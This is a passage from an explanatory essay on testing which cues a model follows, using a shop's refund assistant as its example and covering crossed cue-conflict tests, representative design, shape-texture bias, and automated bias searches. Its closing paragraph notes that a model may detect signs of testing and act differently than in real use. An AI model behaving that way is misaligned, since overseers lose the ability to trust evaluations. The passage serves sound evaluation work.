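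*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a related result from small models learning abstract rules. In some training sets, certain tokens always filled certain roles, and the test reversed those roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, but those with larger vocabularies passed. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that higher-capacity medical models can agree more with one another, though some patients' predictions still depended on which of several equally good models a hospital used.

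These studies used small models or repeated only the fine-tuning, because training a leading model several times would be extremely expensive. Nobody knows how much a leading model's cue weights would change if its developers retrained it. The shop should therefore repeat its crossed test after every retraining, even if the data and settings stay the same.

### Brunswik's objection to crossed cues

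Brunswik would have disliked the crossed test, because he argued in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) that researchers should sample the situations they test as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called representative design. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, set out his case against the usual experiments. If a researcher keeps all objects at the same distance, an object's real size and the size of its image on the retina vary together, so nobody can tell which of them an observer is judging. Crossing the variables separates them, but it makes every combination equally common and may create some that never occur outside the experiment.

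Both complaints apply to the shop. Requests from calm customers without a parcel make up 1% of its traffic but a quarter of the crossed test. And if the tester swaps delivery records between requests, a customer may say an item arrived damaged when the record shows that nothing arrived.

In a 1944 study, Brunswik had an experimenter follow a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stop her at random moments and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations in which size, distance and the other cues varied together as they normally do. Brunswik proposed separating overlapping cues afterwards with statistical methods such as partial correlation.

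That remedy works poorly when cues are as redundant as the shop's. A random sample of 180 requests would contain about four conflict cases, too few for any statistical method to extract much from. Crossed cases are better for finding out which cue the assistant follows, but the shop also needs representative cases to estimate how often the cues conflict. It could draw 2,000 recent requests at random and count the conflicts without running the assistant. If the true share is 2%, the estimate will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of it. If the assistant fails on 5% of crossed conflict cases, the shop should expect one error from conflicts per 1,000 requests at that share. If a later sample put the share of conflicts at 40%, it should expect 20 per 1,000.

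Brunswik expected more studies to combine the two designs. A crossed test built from randomly sampled real requests does this, because everything except the record and the tone still varies naturally.

### The dispute over cue-conflict images

A crossed test can mislead when one cue is harder to recognize than the other. In March 2026, Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues in the images that set shape against texture. People identified the shape 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time, and they often disagreed about the texture. Some of the strong human preference for shape that Geirhos and colleagues measured may therefore reflect how hard the textures were to recognize.

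Kim and colleagues also object to the usual score, which divides correct shape answers by all correct shape and texture answers. A model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score can rise when a model gets worse at textures without getting better at shapes.

Their last complaint is that the test counts only 16 broad categories, although the models choose among 1,000 labels. Convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, identified 20% of shapes and 30% of textures when the researchers restricted answers to the 16 categories, but only 4% and 21% when the networks could use every label.

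The replacement has 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures. Each image shows one cue alone, either as white contours on black or as rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognized 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. For each cue, Kim and colleagues calculate the model's sensitivity from the rank rᵢ of the correct label among all the model's possible answers to image i:

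sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ

A correct label in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2 and in hundredth place as 1/100. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. The new measures change several comparisons between models:

| Model or change | Original test | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, texture preference | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Training that directly promotes shape | No significant change | More shape preference |
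| Training against adversarial inputs | More shape preference | No significant change |
| Storing the weights with fewer bits | More shape preference | Less shape preference |
| Swin compared with the original vision transformer | Less shape preference | Higher shape sensitivity |

The criticism of the old images is convincing, but the images in the replacement test contain no conflict, so they measure how well a model can use each cue alone rather than which one it follows when both are present. These can differ a great deal. Park and colleagues' classifiers recognized far more objects without texture than with a conflicting texture. The new preference score also compares the shapes of some categories with the textures of others. Kim and colleagues judged the replacement partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, which is weak evidence if those expectations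 are wrong.

The shop can test conflicts without any of these three faults. It can have people read the rewritten messages to confirm that the tone and the record are both clear, and it can report the refund rate for each combination of tone and record instead of a single ratio. It should also let the assistant respond in any way it could in real use, such as passing the request to staff, because an assistant forced to choose between paying and refusing may show a preference that customers would never encounter.

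### Searching for cues nobody listed

A crossed test covers only the cues on the list. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that extends the list automatically. It groups the inputs by similarity and shows 30 of them to a language model, which suggests properties that might affect decisions. For each property, the program then writes two versions of many inputs, one with more of the property and one with less, and compares the tested model's decisions on each pair.

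Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence. Suppose the shop writes an angry and a calm version of 1,000 requests, and the decision differs in 50 pairs. In 40 of them the angry version gets the refund, and in 10 the calm one does. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18

If tone had no effect, a result this large would occur about twice in 100,000 tests. Testing many cues makes false alarms more likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of cues. With 100 cues the threshold would be 0.05%, or 50 in 100,000, and this result would still be significant.

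They applied the program to seven models from 2025 that made decisions about job candidates, loans and university applicants. It found known effects of gender and ethnicity, as well as some effects that earlier manual studies had not covered. Two Gemma models' loan approval rates were 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher when applications had a formal tone but the same financial details. QwQ-32B's interview rate was 4.0 points higher when job candidates' Spanish was better, although the job description didn't mention languages.

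To find out how much the program misses, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants. The program detected 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because it is designed to ignore cues that the model cites in its written reasoning, and it wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as such a citation. A tester who wants to know every cue the model uses could leave out the step that excludes cited cues.

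The 85% detection rate applies to cues that the program was given or had generated. The program can't find a cue that the language model never generates. Rewriting can also change more than the intended property, and a quality check removed 42% of the generated cues for this reason.

Other methods start from the data instead of a list of suggestions. In a 2022 talk, *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations*, Steinhardt described a language model trained to state in words how two data sets differ. Steinhardt's group used it to identify shortcuts, then built a distribution shift that broke one of them and lowered the tested model's performance. The shop could use the same approach to compare requests the assistant gets right with those it gets wrong. Steinhardt also reported that tools for explaining a model's decisions, such as maps of the image regions that influenced it, rarely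 distinguished models with planted faults from sound ones.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for examples where the cues conflict, without specifying the cues. If a model has memorized the exceptions to a shared rule, small changes to the input disturb the memorized details more than the rule. Kumar therefore alters every training example slightly and marks the ones whose predictions flip. On photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, giving the marked examples more influence in training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels gave 85.8%.

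Someone at the shop could read the marked requests and might notice that most of the customers wrote calmly. But unusual or mislabelled requests could be just as fragile, so a person still has to work out what the examples have in common. The method also finds nothing if the cues never conflict in the training data.

### When the test itself changes the input

An edited request may differ from real ones in more than tone. The rewritten anger may sound theatrical, or the message may no longer fit the order details. If the assistant then makes a mistake, the tester can't tell whether it followed the tone or reacted to an unfamiliar input.

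Two comparisons help to separate these explanations. The tester can reword angry and calm messages without changing their tone. If the answers change about as often as they do when the tone changes, the editing itself is causing the changes. The tester can also run the assistant on the few natural conflict cases that the shop has collected. There may be only 20, but if the assistant fails on half of those and on 2% of the constructed ones, the constructed cases are too easy or too artificial.

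A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, so its answers in a test may differ from its answers in use. Constructed cases are especially likely to give such signs because they tend to be tidier and more alike than real requests. Building the cases from real requests and comparing the results with the model's decisions in daily use reduces the risk, but can't rule out a difference in situations that haven't yet come up.
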